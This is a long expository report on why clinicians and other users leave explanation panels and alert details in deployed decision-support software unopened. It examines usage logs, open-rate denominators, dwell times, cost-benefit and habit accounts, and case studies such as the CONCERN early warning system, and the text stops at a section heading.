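# Non-use of explanation panels and alert details in deployed decision support

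## What explanation panels and alert details are, and what counts as not using them

Decision support is software that gives a person at work a warning, score or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use it to check prescriptions and to identify patients whose condition may be worsening. Security analysts work from alerts about suspicious network traffic, and programmers get warnings about likely bugs. Many of these tools also give reasons, such as a list of the factors behind a score, a link to the evidence, or a line or two of text inside a warning. Whether people look at these reasons is a separate question from whether the tool is accurate. Researchers have studied it mostly in hospitals, with some work in computer security and software development. The most informative findings concern deployed tools, meaning tools in routine use on real cases, because volunteers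 trying out a prototype in a laboratory don't face the time pressure of waiting patients.

Suppose a doctor orders clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a patient who already takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. A box appears over the order form: "Clarithromycin with simvastatin: risk of severe muscle damage. Severity: high." The box has a button to cancel the order, a button to continue and a small link marked "more information". The link leads to a page on how the antibiotic slows the breakdown of simvastatin, with the studies behind the warning and the patient's latest blood results. The doctor has eleven more patients to see and presses "continue" without opening the link.

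The alert rationale is the reason printed inside the alert, visible without a further click. Alert details are further information that a user reaches by clicking a link or expanding the alert. An explanation panel is a separate screen, pop-out or link that shows why a tool gave its output, and the user has to open it. A typical panel accompanies a risk score and lists the measurements that raised it.

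Designers separate the reason for an alert from its details to keep the alert short. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2018) condensed nine published sets of advice into 58 principles and added two. Under these principles, the top level of the alert shows the danger, its cause and its severity, and the mechanism and background are available on demand. The description of the problem should be shorter than ten words. A pair of clashing drugs can be described within that limit, but a machine-learning score may not fit. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026), Sepsis Watch, a Duke University system that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), analysed 86 variables. The reasons for a score based on that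 many variables cannot be explained in ten words. The division between the levels also varies between hospitals, and Marcilly and colleagues allow the suggested remedy to appear on either level.

The box in the example is an interruptive alert, because it blocks the screen until the doctor responds. A passive alert is an icon, colour or message that the user can ignore. Amusa and colleagues describe pop-ups as the most common form of alert in real deployments, and note that dashboard scores interrupt less but are less visible.

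Non-use means leaving an explanation unopened, or closing it without reading it. It differs from an override, which means continuing with an action despite an alert against it. The doctor in the example did both. A colleague might read the whole linked explanation, decide that a short course with close monitoring is safe, and still override the alert. Another might see the word "high" and cancel the order without opening the explanation.

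### From shown to acted on

For an explanation to affect a decision, the tool has to show it or a link to it, and the user then has to notice, open, read, understand and act on it. An alert rationale does not need to be opened because its text is already on the screen. No single method covers all six steps.

| Step | In the example | Evidence that can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The box appears with its link | Usage logs |
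| Noticed | The doctor sees the link | Observation and eye tracking; interviews, less reliably |
| Opened | The doctor clicks the link | Usage logs |
| Read | The doctor takes in the text | Time stamps, which limit how much anyone could have read; observation and eye tracking |
| Understood | The doctor could say why the drugs clash | Questions to the user, mostly in experiments |
| Acted on | The doctor changes the order because of the text | Override statistics for the choice itself; experiments, interface changes and outcome trials for its cause |

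Time stamps give the dwell time, the time between an alert's appearance and its dismissal. One second is too short to read a long paragraph, but forty seconds is weak evidence of reading because the doctor may have taken a phone call. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and traced their accounts through a similar chain, from detecting an alert to choosing a response. They concluded that override rates and response times are insufficient measures on their own. A doctor may dismiss an alert quickly after recognising it correctly at a glance, or slowly because the wording is hard to understand.

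Override counts are also limited, because they don't show whether users read the alert's text. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), a study of an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease, reports 742 overrides in 1,243 firings. In 188 of those firings the user gave "will review chart" as the reason, and in 283 the user said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. Some of these users may have taken the alert seriously and put off acting on it, while others may have clicked the nearest plausible answer, but both are counted as overrides.

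### Openings per alert, per patient or per user

An open rate is the number of times users opened an explanation divided by the number of times they could have opened it. Openings are easy to count, but whoever calculates the rate must decide what qualifies as an opportunity to open one, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

In a hypothetical month, software showed 100 doctors 2,000 alerts about 250 patients, and the doctors opened the details 50 times. Dividing the 50 opens by alerts gives 2.5%, by patients 20%, and by doctors 50%. Only the 2.5% is an open rate in the strict sense, because each alert with a link was a chance to open the details. The 50% is easy to misread as "half the doctors use the feature". If five doctors opened the details ten times each, only 5% of the doctors used the feature.

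Real denominators can differ by more than the invented ones. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) analysed logs from March 2017 to December 2018 for a single alert at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert reminded physicians to check whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. The logs contained 66,049 alerts for 1,874 patients and 1,152 physicians. The same number of openings would therefore give a rate about 35 times higher per patient than per alert, and about 57 times higher per physician than per alert.

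The gap arose largely because the alert returned each time a physician opened the patient's record, until someone acted on it. On average, a physician received about eight alerts for the same patient. Someone who read the guideline the first time had little to learn from the next seven alerts, but a per-alert rate would count those seven sensible dismissals as missed chances. For repeating alerts, it is fairer to use only the first showing to each physician for each patient as the denominator. With a passive display, the software may count a chance every time the icon is on the screen, even though the user may never have noticed it.

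Even with a good denominator, an open rate gives only a minimum estimate of non-use, because some people open a panel and close it without reading it.

### When reading is worth the time

Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, reviewed existing studies, mainly on knowledge-based systems, which are programs that reason from a store of expert knowledge. They concluded that people will probably not use an explanation if getting it takes "too much" effort. They also concluded that explanations matter to users when something in the output looks wrong, when the user wants to learn, or when the user lacks knowledge that the task requires. They therefore recommended that software provide explanations automatically where it can do so unobtrusively, or else through hypertext links, and fit them to the case at hand.

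Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea in five experiments with 731 paid online participants. Participants had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. Some also got an explanation, either a highlighted path on the maze or the same path in words ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path ran through a wall, so anyone who checked the path could catch the error. The outcome measure was overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

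In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone, people with the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong answers than people with only the suggestion. The written directions, which took effort to trace, did no better than no explanation. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one. In the last study, participants chose between a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and a maze with an explanation for fewer credits, an amount the software adjusted according to their choices. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

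These results are consistent with people weighing the effort of checking an explanation against its benefit. The studies have limits, most of which Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were crowdworkers with little at stake, and the explanations were perfect, which real ones seldom are. The explanation was also visible without a click, so the studies tested whether people checked it, not whether they would have opened it. The AI was wrong in one maze out of five, so checking had a fair chance of catching an error.

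The account reduces to a simple rule. A person reads when

p × v > c

where p is the chance that reading changes the decision, v is the value of that change and c is the cost of the time. The product on the left is an average. In most cases the reader ends up doing what he or she would have done anyway, and the reading was worth nothing for that decision. In a share p of cases the decision changes, and the reader gains v.

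*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013), a 1990s paper that went online later, gives a more formal version of the same logic. Horvitz and Barry were designing displays for the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines at NASA. They defined the value of revealing a piece of information as the expected utility of the best action with it, minus the expected utility of the best action without it, so the value is zero if the action stays the same. They then weighed this value against the harm caused by taking time to review the information, which can be large when an engine is failing and every second of delay makes the outcome worse.

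Suppose, for example, that a doctor would give up ten minutes (600 seconds) to get one changed decision. If the chance of a change is 1%, reading the panel is worth up to 6 seconds, and if the chance is 5%, it is worth up to 30. Under the rule, the doctor would read a panel that takes 15 seconds only in the second case, since the break-even chance is 2.5%. Over 100 alerts at 1%, a doctor who read every panel would spend 25 minutes to gain one changed decision worth ten minutes.

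The rule describes behaviour without showing that it is right. The user estimates p, and someone who has stopped opening panels cannot find out that the estimate is too low. Also, c falls on the doctor while much of v goes to the patient, so a v of 600 seconds may be far too small for a dangerous drug combination. On the other hand, a good alert rationale lowers p for the details behind it because it already gives the user the main reason, so a low open rate can mean that the rationale was enough.

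Time pressure, alert volume and placement can each change whether someone uses a panel or alert details, though not all through the same term. Time pressure means having less time for a decision than the person would otherwise take, because of a deadline, a queue or competing tasks. It raises c. If a full waiting room makes each second count three times as much, the 15-second panel counts as 45 seconds, and the doctor skips it even at 5%.

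Alert volume should affect use mainly through p. When a hospital adds alerts that are mostly irrelevant, the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that turn out to be correct) falls, and users learn to expect nothing new from the next one. Positive predictive value is still distinct from p, since a correct alert about a combination that the doctor chose on purpose has a p near zero. More alerts of the same quality should leave p unchanged and raise c only as reading time adds up. The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction, objecting to volume when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once.

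Placement changes c through clicks, scrolling and waiting. Marcilly and colleagues list reports of alerts that took 8 to 15 seconds to appear. If a panel takes 15 seconds to appear and another 15 to read, c rises to 30 seconds, and the doctor with a 5% chance no longer gains anything by reading it. Placement also determines whether users notice the link at all, and those who don't notice it never consider whether to open it. The three pressures have little effect on v, which depends on the stakes, such as the bonus in the maze studies.

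### Habit as a rival account

A different explanation has no weighing in it. Research on how people use software includes a "habit/automaticity perspective", which *Research Note—Two Competing Perspectives on Automatic Use* describes as use that arises from force of habit, without the person forming an evaluation or an intention. Applied to alerts, the box appears and the hand clicks. Wang and colleagues expressed this as a formula for habit strength H, which starts at zero and changes with every alert:

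H(next) = H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is the speed of learning. Ten dismissals in a row raise H from 0 to about 0.65 when α is 0.1, but only to about 0.10 when α is 0.01. The formula does not include the alert's content, the stakes or the reading time.

"Alert fatigue" means a decline in response to alerts that observers attribute to their number, repetition or irrelevance. A lower p, a higher c or a stronger habit could each cause such a decline, so identifying alert fatigue does not establish which account is right. Logs of quick dismissals do not establish this either, because a doctor who has correctly learned that an alert never contains anything new will dismiss it as fast as a doctor who has stopped thinking about it, and will build up the same H.

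The accounts predict different behavior when the physician can see that v or c has changed, for instance when a hospital shortens a panel or moves its text into the alert itself. A physician who weighs v against c should start reading more almost at once, while one acting from habit should keep clicking for a while, because H in the formula falls only after the physician has responded to an alert in some other way.

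## Usage logs of how often explanations are opened

An audit log is the record that software keeps of its users' actions. Each entry lists the user, the time, the screen and, in a hospital, the patient. Hospitals keep these logs mainly to check who has looked at whose record, but researchers can also use them to count how often staff open an explanation during real work, without relying on staff's memory or candor. However, a log contains only the actions that the software's developers chose to store.

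*Feasibility and impact of an evidence-based electronic decision support system for diabetes* (2013), the protocol for a trial in family medicine, describes a log that would have been close to ideal. The software produced messages about a patient, such as reminders or drug interaction warnings. Doctors could see on the main screen that a message was waiting, but had to click to read it. For every message, the log would record whether the doctor opened it, expanded a short reminder into a longer one, or asked for the information behind it. The researchers planned to calculate a percentage for each action.

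In the end, the log for the trial reported in *Computerized clinical decision support system for diabetes in primary care* (2020) did not include the clicks that opened messages. It included only what doctors did afterwards, such as asking for details, disabling a reminder or giving feedback on it. It also stored each different message only once, so a message that came up many times could look the same as one that came up once. The log is therefore an incomplete record of both how often doctors opened messages and how often they could have.

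A log can show that someone opened a page without showing that they read it. *Analyzing Information Seeking and Drug-Safety Alert Response by Health Care Professionals* (2015) used viewing times from the logs of UpToDate, an online medical reference work, to estimate the difference. The study divided page views into "short clicks" and "long clicks" at 143.79 seconds, a cut-off based on the spread of viewing times. Users reached topics with mostly short clicks through an average of about 29 different search terms, compared with about 10 for topics with mostly long clicks. Perhaps many of the short visits came from people who were looking for something else. A cut-off of more than two minutes may suit a reference article, but it is too long for most explanation panels, because a nurse can take in a list of five risk factors in ten seconds.

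Usage logs don't record when someone reads an alert's rationale, because reading it takes no click. If a tool shows its main reason in plain view, someone who looks only at clicks may conclude that nobody wants the explanation.

### The CONCERN Early Warning System

The most detailed launch counts for an explanation panel in a deployed tool come from CONCERN, which uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to predict whether a hospital patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. The software treats departures from routine as signs that a nurse is worried. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who notices subtle changes in a patient and checks the vital signs every two hours, when ward policy requires a check only every six. Another nurse might hold back a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is lower than usual.

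Every hour, CONCERN calculates a new risk level and displays it as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list. Nurses and prescribers see this list at login and use it to choose a patient's chart. Double-clicking the icon opens the Detailed Prediction Screen, which lists the factors behind the score, shows a trend line of up to 72 hours and compares the patient with others in the hospital. Clicking a factor shows the clinical data behind it. In this report's terms, the icon is a passive alert and the screen is an explanation panel.

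The developers chose this layout after clinicians in design sessions and focus groups said they did not want interruptive alarms, according to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021). Focus groups also said it was important that the model be explainable, which was one reason the developers chose a simple statistical model at that stage. The version in the trial used gradient-boosted decision trees, a more complex method, but kept the list of factors. The protocol's planned measures included an analysis of log files, and *Assessing CONCERN* (Moy, Cato and colleagues, 2021) had already used the application's logs to study how staff used it.

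In a log analysis published in 2025, 393 clinicians launched the Detailed Prediction Screen 2,572 times. Nurses made 59% of the launches, and ordering providers (staff who can prescribe drugs and order tests) made 37.7%. Most launches (89.9%) happened during day shifts.

The launch and clinician counts come from the same log, so they give a sound average of 6.5 launches per clinician, but this covers only clinicians who opened the screen at least once. If those launches were spread over the full year that the trial ran at each site, the average user opened the screen about once every eight weeks.

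It is harder to tell whether nurses were keener users than prescribers, because wards usually have more nurses and the 59% may reflect only headcount. By the cost-benefit rule described earlier, prescribers should often gain more from the screen, since its factors largely describe what the nurses have been doing. For example, a doctor who visits the ward twice a day may not know that a nurse has just taken three extra sets of vital signs, while the nurse already knows why she took them.

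*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the displayed factors may help prescribers, who expect to see changes in vital signs, to accept a nurse's subtler evidence.

Nurses can learn from the screen too, especially at the start of a shift, when they have not seen what the previous nurse did. In *Designing and testing clinical simulations of an early warning system* (2024), Kang, Rossetti and colleagues tested a prototype with 17 nurses in six simulated sessions. In one session, the breakdown of the score showed that a colleague had been taking vital signs more often, and the participant inferred that the patient was under closer watch. The scenario required the nurses to use the prototype, so the study shows what nurses can learn from the screen but not how often they would look at it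 when busy.

The figure for day shifts is also difficult to interpret. Day shifts had 89.9% of launches but make up only about half the working time if shifts last 12 hours, as is typical in hospitals. The difference is unclear evidence about time pressure, because daytime ward rounds, admissions and discharges leave less time for reading but create more decisions for which the screen could be useful. More staff also work during the day. Without the number of people on duty or the number of log-ins on each shift, the figure doesn't show that a clinician working days was more likely to open the screen than one working nights.

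*Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) used log files from the four-hospital trial to compare launches across groups of patients. It found no significant difference by sex, race, ethnicity or primary language, though a small difference is still possible. Such a comparison doesn't require a count of every glance at the icon, as long as staff had similar opportunities to see it for each group.

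### Why 2,572 launches do not give an open rate

The intervention arm of the trial had 37 hospital units and 33,024 encounters (hospital stays). It is unclear whether the 2,572 launches cover the whole trial, which ran from October 2020 to October 2021 at one health system and from October 2021 to October 2022 at the other. If the log covers only one site or part of a year, dividing the launches by all 33,024 stays would understate the launch rate.

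Even if the dates agree, the log may also include launches for patients whose stays are not among the 33,024. Rossetti and colleagues started with 79,049 encounters on the study units and excluded 18,156 that did not meet their criteria, including some for patients with an order not to resuscitate. Staff may have opened the Detailed Prediction Screen for some of the excluded patients.

Patients also moved between units, and the icon appeared only while they were on an intervention unit. A patient could spend three days on a unit with the icon and two on a unit without it. For the analysis of length of stay, the researchers assigned each encounter to the group in which the patient had spent the most time. That is reasonable for a trial, but some stays counted as usual care may have included days when staff could open the screen.

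Sources can also mislabel the unit being counted. The April 2026 slides *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) label both the 33,024 and the total of 60,893 across both arms as patients. The trial report calls them encounters, which must be correct because it counts only 58,994 different patients on the study units before any exclusions. Someone relying on the slides would therefore mistake launches per encounter for launches per patient.

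Even if these problems were resolved, the result would be launches per stay, not an open rate. The average stay in the intervention group lasted 157.9 hours. The score first appeared after 24 hours and changed hourly, so a patient who remained on intervention units would have had about 134 scores. Several nurses and prescribers would have seen the icon at different times. Clinicians could therefore have had anywhere from one to several hundred chances to open the screen per stay.

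Most of those opportunities were probably not worth taking, because a nurse has little reason to double-click when the icon is green and the patient looks well. The protocol aimed to limit red icons to about 2–3% of patients. It gives 20–25% for yellow in one passage and 10% in another, but under either figure most patients would be green at any given time.

A better denominator would be based on changes in colour. Under the protocol, an asterisk would appear beside any icon that had changed within the past hour, which is a natural moment to ask why. For each change to yellow or red, an analyst could find every clinician who then viewed the patient list and count how many opened the screen before the next change. This would require logging patient-list views as well as launches, but it would measure use when the explanation contained new information. Columbia University's page *CONCERN Early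 Warning System (EWS)* describes a toolkit for introducing the system at other hospitals, and new sites could log both from the start.

Staff could have acted on CONCERN even if launches were few, because the colour of the icon may have been enough to prompt someone to go to the bedside. The trial found lower mortality in the intervention group.

### Counting the people who never open anything

The 393 clinicians are those who opened the screen. To calculate the share who opened it, we would need the number of nurses and prescribers who could have done so. The number of units can't be used instead, because staffing differs between units and doctors often work across several.

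Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a list of everyone who has access. *Segmenting Clinicians' Usage Patterns of a Digital Health Tool in Resource-Limited Settings* (2022) did so for UpToDate. Of the 1,681 clinicians enrolled, 249 (14.8%) never used the tool. The other 1,432 made more than three million clicks in 398,089 sessions over the year. They averaged 278 sessions each, but the median was 187 because a few people used the tool far more than the rest, including one with 3,326 sessions. The 14.8% should not be applied to explanation panels, because clinicians consult UpToDate with their own questions, while an explanation panel is attached to a score they didn't ask for. The uneven pattern of use is more likely to carry over.

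Use was more concentrated in a small study of a separate report that clinicians had to log in to see. *Implementing an mHealth system for substance use disorders in primary care* (2016) followed 17 clinicians who had access to data from patients using a recovery app called Seva. After 11 months, five had never opened the report, nine had logged in on an average of 3.56 days, and three had logged in on an average of 71.68 days. Those three accounted for about 87% of all login days. The average across all 17 clinicians was 14.5 days, which is not close to the average for any of the three groups.

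The imbalance arose because the clinic had decided that a few people would check the report once or twice a week and tell their colleagues about anything that needed action. The heaviest user had been assigned this task, and two members of the research team also logged in often. The log would correctly count a clinician who never opened the report as a non-user of the software, but that clinician could still have heard from a colleague that a patient had relapsed.

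The same could happen with CONCERN, which its designers intended for whole care teams. If a nurse opens the Detailed Prediction Screen, sees what has changed and phones the doctor, the log shows one launch by one person, although the explanation has reached two. An average of 6.5 launches per user could also come from a few people who opened the screen often and several hundred who opened it once after their training and never again. Distinguishing that pattern from more even use would require the distribution of launches across users.

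### A COVID-19 score with two displays

In the spring of 2020, doctors in New York needed to free hospital beds by finding patients who could safely go home. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (2020) describes the model that Razavian, Major and colleagues built to help find them. It predicted whether a patient would get through the next 96 hours without an adverse event such as death, intensive care or a need for substantial oxygen support. Doctors began to see its scores on 15 May 2020, and the software updated each eligible patient's score every 30 minutes.

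The score appeared in two places. In the patient list, one column showed it in a coloured oval. Hovering over the oval opened a box with a trend line, the variables behind the score and each variable's contribution. The score also appeared in a COVID-19 summary report on a single patient, which showed the same explanation without the need to hover, alongside vital signs, laboratory results and medications.

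Between 16 May and 5 June 2020, the scores appeared in 1,122 patient lists and 3,374 summary reports. The reports were an alternative way to see the scores, and users could open them without going through a list. The ratio of reports to lists, about 300%, is therefore not an open rate.

The two counts are no better when taken separately. The count for lists goes up by one each time a user opens a list with the scores in it, so a list of 15 patients would offer 15 explanations but add only one to the count. Users opened an explanation from the list by hovering, and neither count includes hovers. The count for reports can overstate use, because everyone who opened a report had the explanation available on the page, but many may have come for the laboratory results and never looked at it.

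Razavian and colleagues took the counts as an early sign of adoption. Views of lists with the scores rose over the three weeks as more users added the column, while views of the reports fell, possibly because the hospitals had fewer COVID-19 patients. The counts are fair evidence that the scores were appearing on users' screens, but they don't indicate whether anyone read the reasons for the scores.

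In this case the reasons could have been useful. The model couldn't distinguish a patient who had a breathing mask for long-standing sleep apnoea from one who had it for acute respiratory failure. It would rate both as high risk, and a doctor who saw oxygen support at the top of the list of factors could discount the score for the patient with sleep apnoea. A doctor could also discount a score that was based on a wrongly recorded breathing rate. The model also treated an abnormally low body temperature as mildly protective, which makes little clinical sense and should have made an attentive reader suspicious. In the earlier rule, p was well above zero for such patients. We can't tell from the display counts how many doctors caught these problems.

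### Links to outside sources

Many tools link to reference material instead of explaining a particular score. An infobutton is a button in a health record that opens reference sources chosen to fit the context, such as an article about the drug on the screen. Clinicians may click it to check a recommendation or to answer a question of their own. *Usability and Acceptance of the Librarian Infobutton Tailoring Environment* cites studies in which clinicians raised about one question for every two patients, and more than 60% of the questions went unanswered.

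These figures limit how high the open rate per button can be. Suppose a record shows an infobutton beside each of a patient's 15 drugs. Two patients then have 30 buttons and, on average, prompt one question. A clinician who used an infobutton for every question would open only one button in 30, so a rate of 3.3% would reflect full use in this example. The relevant denominator is the number of questions, but a click log includes only those that led to a click, so the rest have to be counted by observing clinicians or asking them.

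The rate at which users open details is easier to calculate for browser security warnings. Each warning fills the page and has a single "more information" link, so the user has one clear chance to open the details each time it appears. An analyst can divide clicks by warnings, except when warnings about the same site repeat.

For an AI assistant, the rate at which users open sources depends on whether links or answers are counted. An answer with six source links counts as six opportunities by the first method and one by the second. A user who opens a single source to check the only doubtful claim has opened one-sixth of the links but may have checked everything that needed checking. Use of a reasoning summary, a short account of how the assistant reached its answer, is simpler to count if the user has to expand it.

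Some explanations exist only because a user asked for one. When a security analyst pastes a suspicious command into a language model and asks what it does, the log records a request and a reply. Dividing replies shown by replies requested would give an open rate of nearly 100%, which is meaningless because there was no explanation to leave unopened. It is more useful to divide the number of requests by the number of alerts the analyst handled, including those for which they requested no explanation. The alerts are usually logged in another system, so someone has to match the two logs by user and time before they can be used to measure non-use.

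## How long alerts stay on screen before they are closed

Reading an alert's rationale leaves no click in the log, so researchers rely mainly on dwell time, the difference between the time stamps for when the alert appears and when it is closed. If an alert appears at 10:14:03.2 and the doctor presses "continue" at 10:14:05.6, the dwell time is 2.4 seconds.

Those 2.4 seconds include noticing the box, reading it, deciding what to do and moving the mouse to the button, so dwell time is an upper limit on reading time.

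Researchers seldom report how long alerts stay on screen. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at physicians. Twelve reviews gave the number of alerts and ten gave override rates, but only two gave response times and one the time to process an alert.

### Dwell times in deployed systems

McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) showed in *Alert dwell time* that old log files were enough to calculate how long alerts stay on screen. They used three years of records to time 25,965 alerts about 777 different drug interactions. The median time was 8 seconds, and times ranged from 1 second to 4,913 seconds (about 82 minutes). The median suits such data because a few extreme values can distort the mean. For example, one alert of 4,913 seconds among 999 alerts of 8 seconds would raise the mean to about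 13 seconds but leave the median at 8.

The ten most frequent interactions produced a third of the alerts, and prescribers closed those alerts faster than ones that occurred only once. *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives the median times as 7 and 11 seconds, but its account of the study may not be exact, since it also gives the number of alerts as over 100,000.

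A larger study found much shorter times. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed the 75 most common interruptive alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics from June 2015 to November 2016. The log covered 1.2 million alerts and 3,796 providers (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants). In the hospitals, the median time was 2.4 seconds, and providers closed 67% of alerts in under 3 seconds and 26% in under 2. In the outpatient clinics, the median was 3.6 seconds, and providers closed 39% in under 3 seconds and 9% in under 2.

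These results are compatible with the 8 seconds that McDaniel and colleagues found, because the two studies timed different alerts. Elias and colleagues left out drug-interaction alerts because Duke's software could not time them accurately. Most of the alerts they did time were about missing data or forgotten tasks. Alerts about patient safety stayed on screen for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the rest.

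Alerts that took more than one click to close stayed on screen for a median of 6.7 seconds. Many of them required the provider to type a reply or pick one from a menu, which takes several seconds even for someone who has skipped the text, so the median doesn't establish that providers read the alerts. Elias and colleagues suggest that such steps may also increase the time spent thinking about a critical alert.

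The shortest times come from a hospital in Taipei. *A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time* (2021) covers about 3.2 million alerts in 100 categories, from December 2019 to February 2021. Researchers installed a separate program that recorded which window was at the front of the screen, then matched its records to the alert log. The median dwell time across the categories was 1.3 seconds. The most frequent alerts were administrative, such as reminders with little or no clinical content.

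One of the ten most frequent alert categories in Taipei had a median time on screen of 0.027 seconds, which is too short for anyone to see the box and press a button. Perhaps the user was already pressing a key when the box appeared, or the software closed the window by itself. Either way, it would be wrong to count these alerts as ones that someone chose not to read.

The longest dwell time in Taipei was 9,187 seconds, more than two and a half hours, which the researchers attribute to the user being away from the keyboard. Elias and colleagues excluded dwell times over ten minutes for a similar reason, but that cut-off still leaves shorter interruptions in the data, such as a four-minute phone call.

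### How many words fit into three seconds

At an assumed reading speed of four words a second, an adult can read 12 words of ordinary English prose in three seconds, without spending any of that time using the mouse. The speed is a round figure, and a doctor skimming familiar vocabulary may read faster, but it lets us compare how long alerts stay on screen with how long they take to read.

Elias and colleagues printed the wording of the most common alerts at Duke. The table lists five of them, each with the median dwell time for hospital alerts of the same type.

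| Alert | Words | Seconds to read at 4 words a second | Median dwell for that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dosing weight entered for the patient | 36 | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Allergies not verified | 8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| No order for admission | 10 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Epidural together with an anticoagulant | 26 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Patient may need irradiated blood | 30 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

Each median covers a whole type of alert, so it isn't the exact time for the alert in its row. If providers gave the dosing-weight alert the 2.1 seconds typical of its type, they had time to read about eight words, and its first sentence has ten. Even someone reading twice as fast would need 4.5 seconds for the whole text, so most providers can't have read it through each time it appeared.

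The allergy alert, by contrast, can be read in 2 seconds. Its full text is "Allergies have not been verified during this encounter". A provider could have read every word and still closed it in under 3 seconds, so the 67% does not measure how many alerts went unread.

The safety alerts fall in between. Half of those in hospital were closed within 5.2 seconds, which is enough time to read about 21 words. A quarter were closed within 2.3 seconds, while another quarter stayed up for at least 11.7 seconds, more than enough time to read any of the texts in the table. Providers seem to have read some of these alerts fully and barely looked at others.

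Another test of whether people read alerts doesn't require assuming a reading speed. If they read alerts to the end, longer alerts should stay on screen longer. In Taipei, where messages ranged from 4 to 278 words, the researchers found no significant link between length and dwell time, and suggested that physicians weren't reading the messages completely, whatever their length. That interpretation is reasonable, but longer messages tended to belong to the more frequent categories, which users closed faster, so frequency could have hidden a modest effect of length.

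A more recent alert had a short text and stayed on screen longer. Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, studied an alert that appeared at clinics around Detroit when a prescriber signed for an unsuitable antibiotic, or too long a course, for a sinus infection. A 14-word sentence named the two preferred drugs and the five-day course, and ready-made prescriptions for both appeared below it. Between April and August 2025, prescribers took a median of 7 seconds to respond, twice as long as the sentence takes to read at four words a second.

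The recommended treatment went to 30% of patients, up from 7% in the same months of 2024. The comparison is unadjusted, and something else may have changed between the two years. It also can't separate the effect of the sentence from that of the ready-made prescriptions, which a doctor could accept without taking in the reason for them. Still, an alert that was on screen for only a few seconds may have changed the treatment many patients received.

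### Recognising an alert without reading it

Some of the quickest dismissals may come from providers who recognised a familiar alert at a glance. Elias and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they think many of the dismissals that took under 2 seconds were habitual and involved little conscious intention.

Providers closed one new alert faster as they became familiar with it. The alert appeared in outpatient clinics when a patient's blood pressure was too high, and prompted the provider to choose or type an explanation or planned response. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there. Providers may have stopped reading the text, but they may also have learned where their usual answer was in the list. They don't need to reread an unchanged question each time, as long as they still check the blood pressure,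 which differs between patients.

Dwell time may also be longer for safety alerts partly because providers are less familiar with them. Safety alerts made up 59 of the 75 alerts at Duke but only about 4% of the firings. About 2,100 providers were active in a typical month, so each saw on average one or two safety alerts a month, spread over 59 different texts. At that rate, a provider would see any particular safety alert about once every three years. Elias and colleagues offer rarity as an alternative to the explanation that providers slow down for clinically important alerts.

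Researchers need to show the same alerts to people with different histories of seeing alerts to separate the effect of familiarity from that of the alerts' content. Baysari and colleagues did this with 127 university students who had never prescribed on a computer. The students placed 60 fictional orders in the training version of a commercial prescribing system and were told to work as quickly as possible. Alerts appeared on 6, 30 or 48 of these orders (10%, 50% or 80%), depending on the group. Everyone then placed the same 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts.

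Students who had seen few alerts earlier kept the ten test alerts open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 seconds for those who had seen a moderate number and 10.2 seconds for those who had seen many. The relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference. Baysari and colleagues suggest that, because the students got no feedback on their responses, they learned that they didn't need to spend time on alerts.

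For most students in the groups with more alerts, the drop of about five seconds in dwell time probably reflects quicker processing. The three groups responded correctly to 87%, 91% and 86% of the test alerts, with no significant difference between them, and dwell time did not predict whether a response was correct. Half of the test alerts were relevant and required the student to cancel the order, so a student who overrode everything without reading would have scored only about 50%. Even the groups with more alerts must therefore have been telling relevant alerts from irrelevant ones.

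The students did do worse on alerts that required them to cancel an order, which is the error to expect from people who override alerts too readily. They were also far slower than the staff at Duke or in Taipei. Ten seconds is enough time to read about 40 words, so the experiment can't show what happens when an alert is open for only one or two seconds.

### Alerts that doctors opened when they chose

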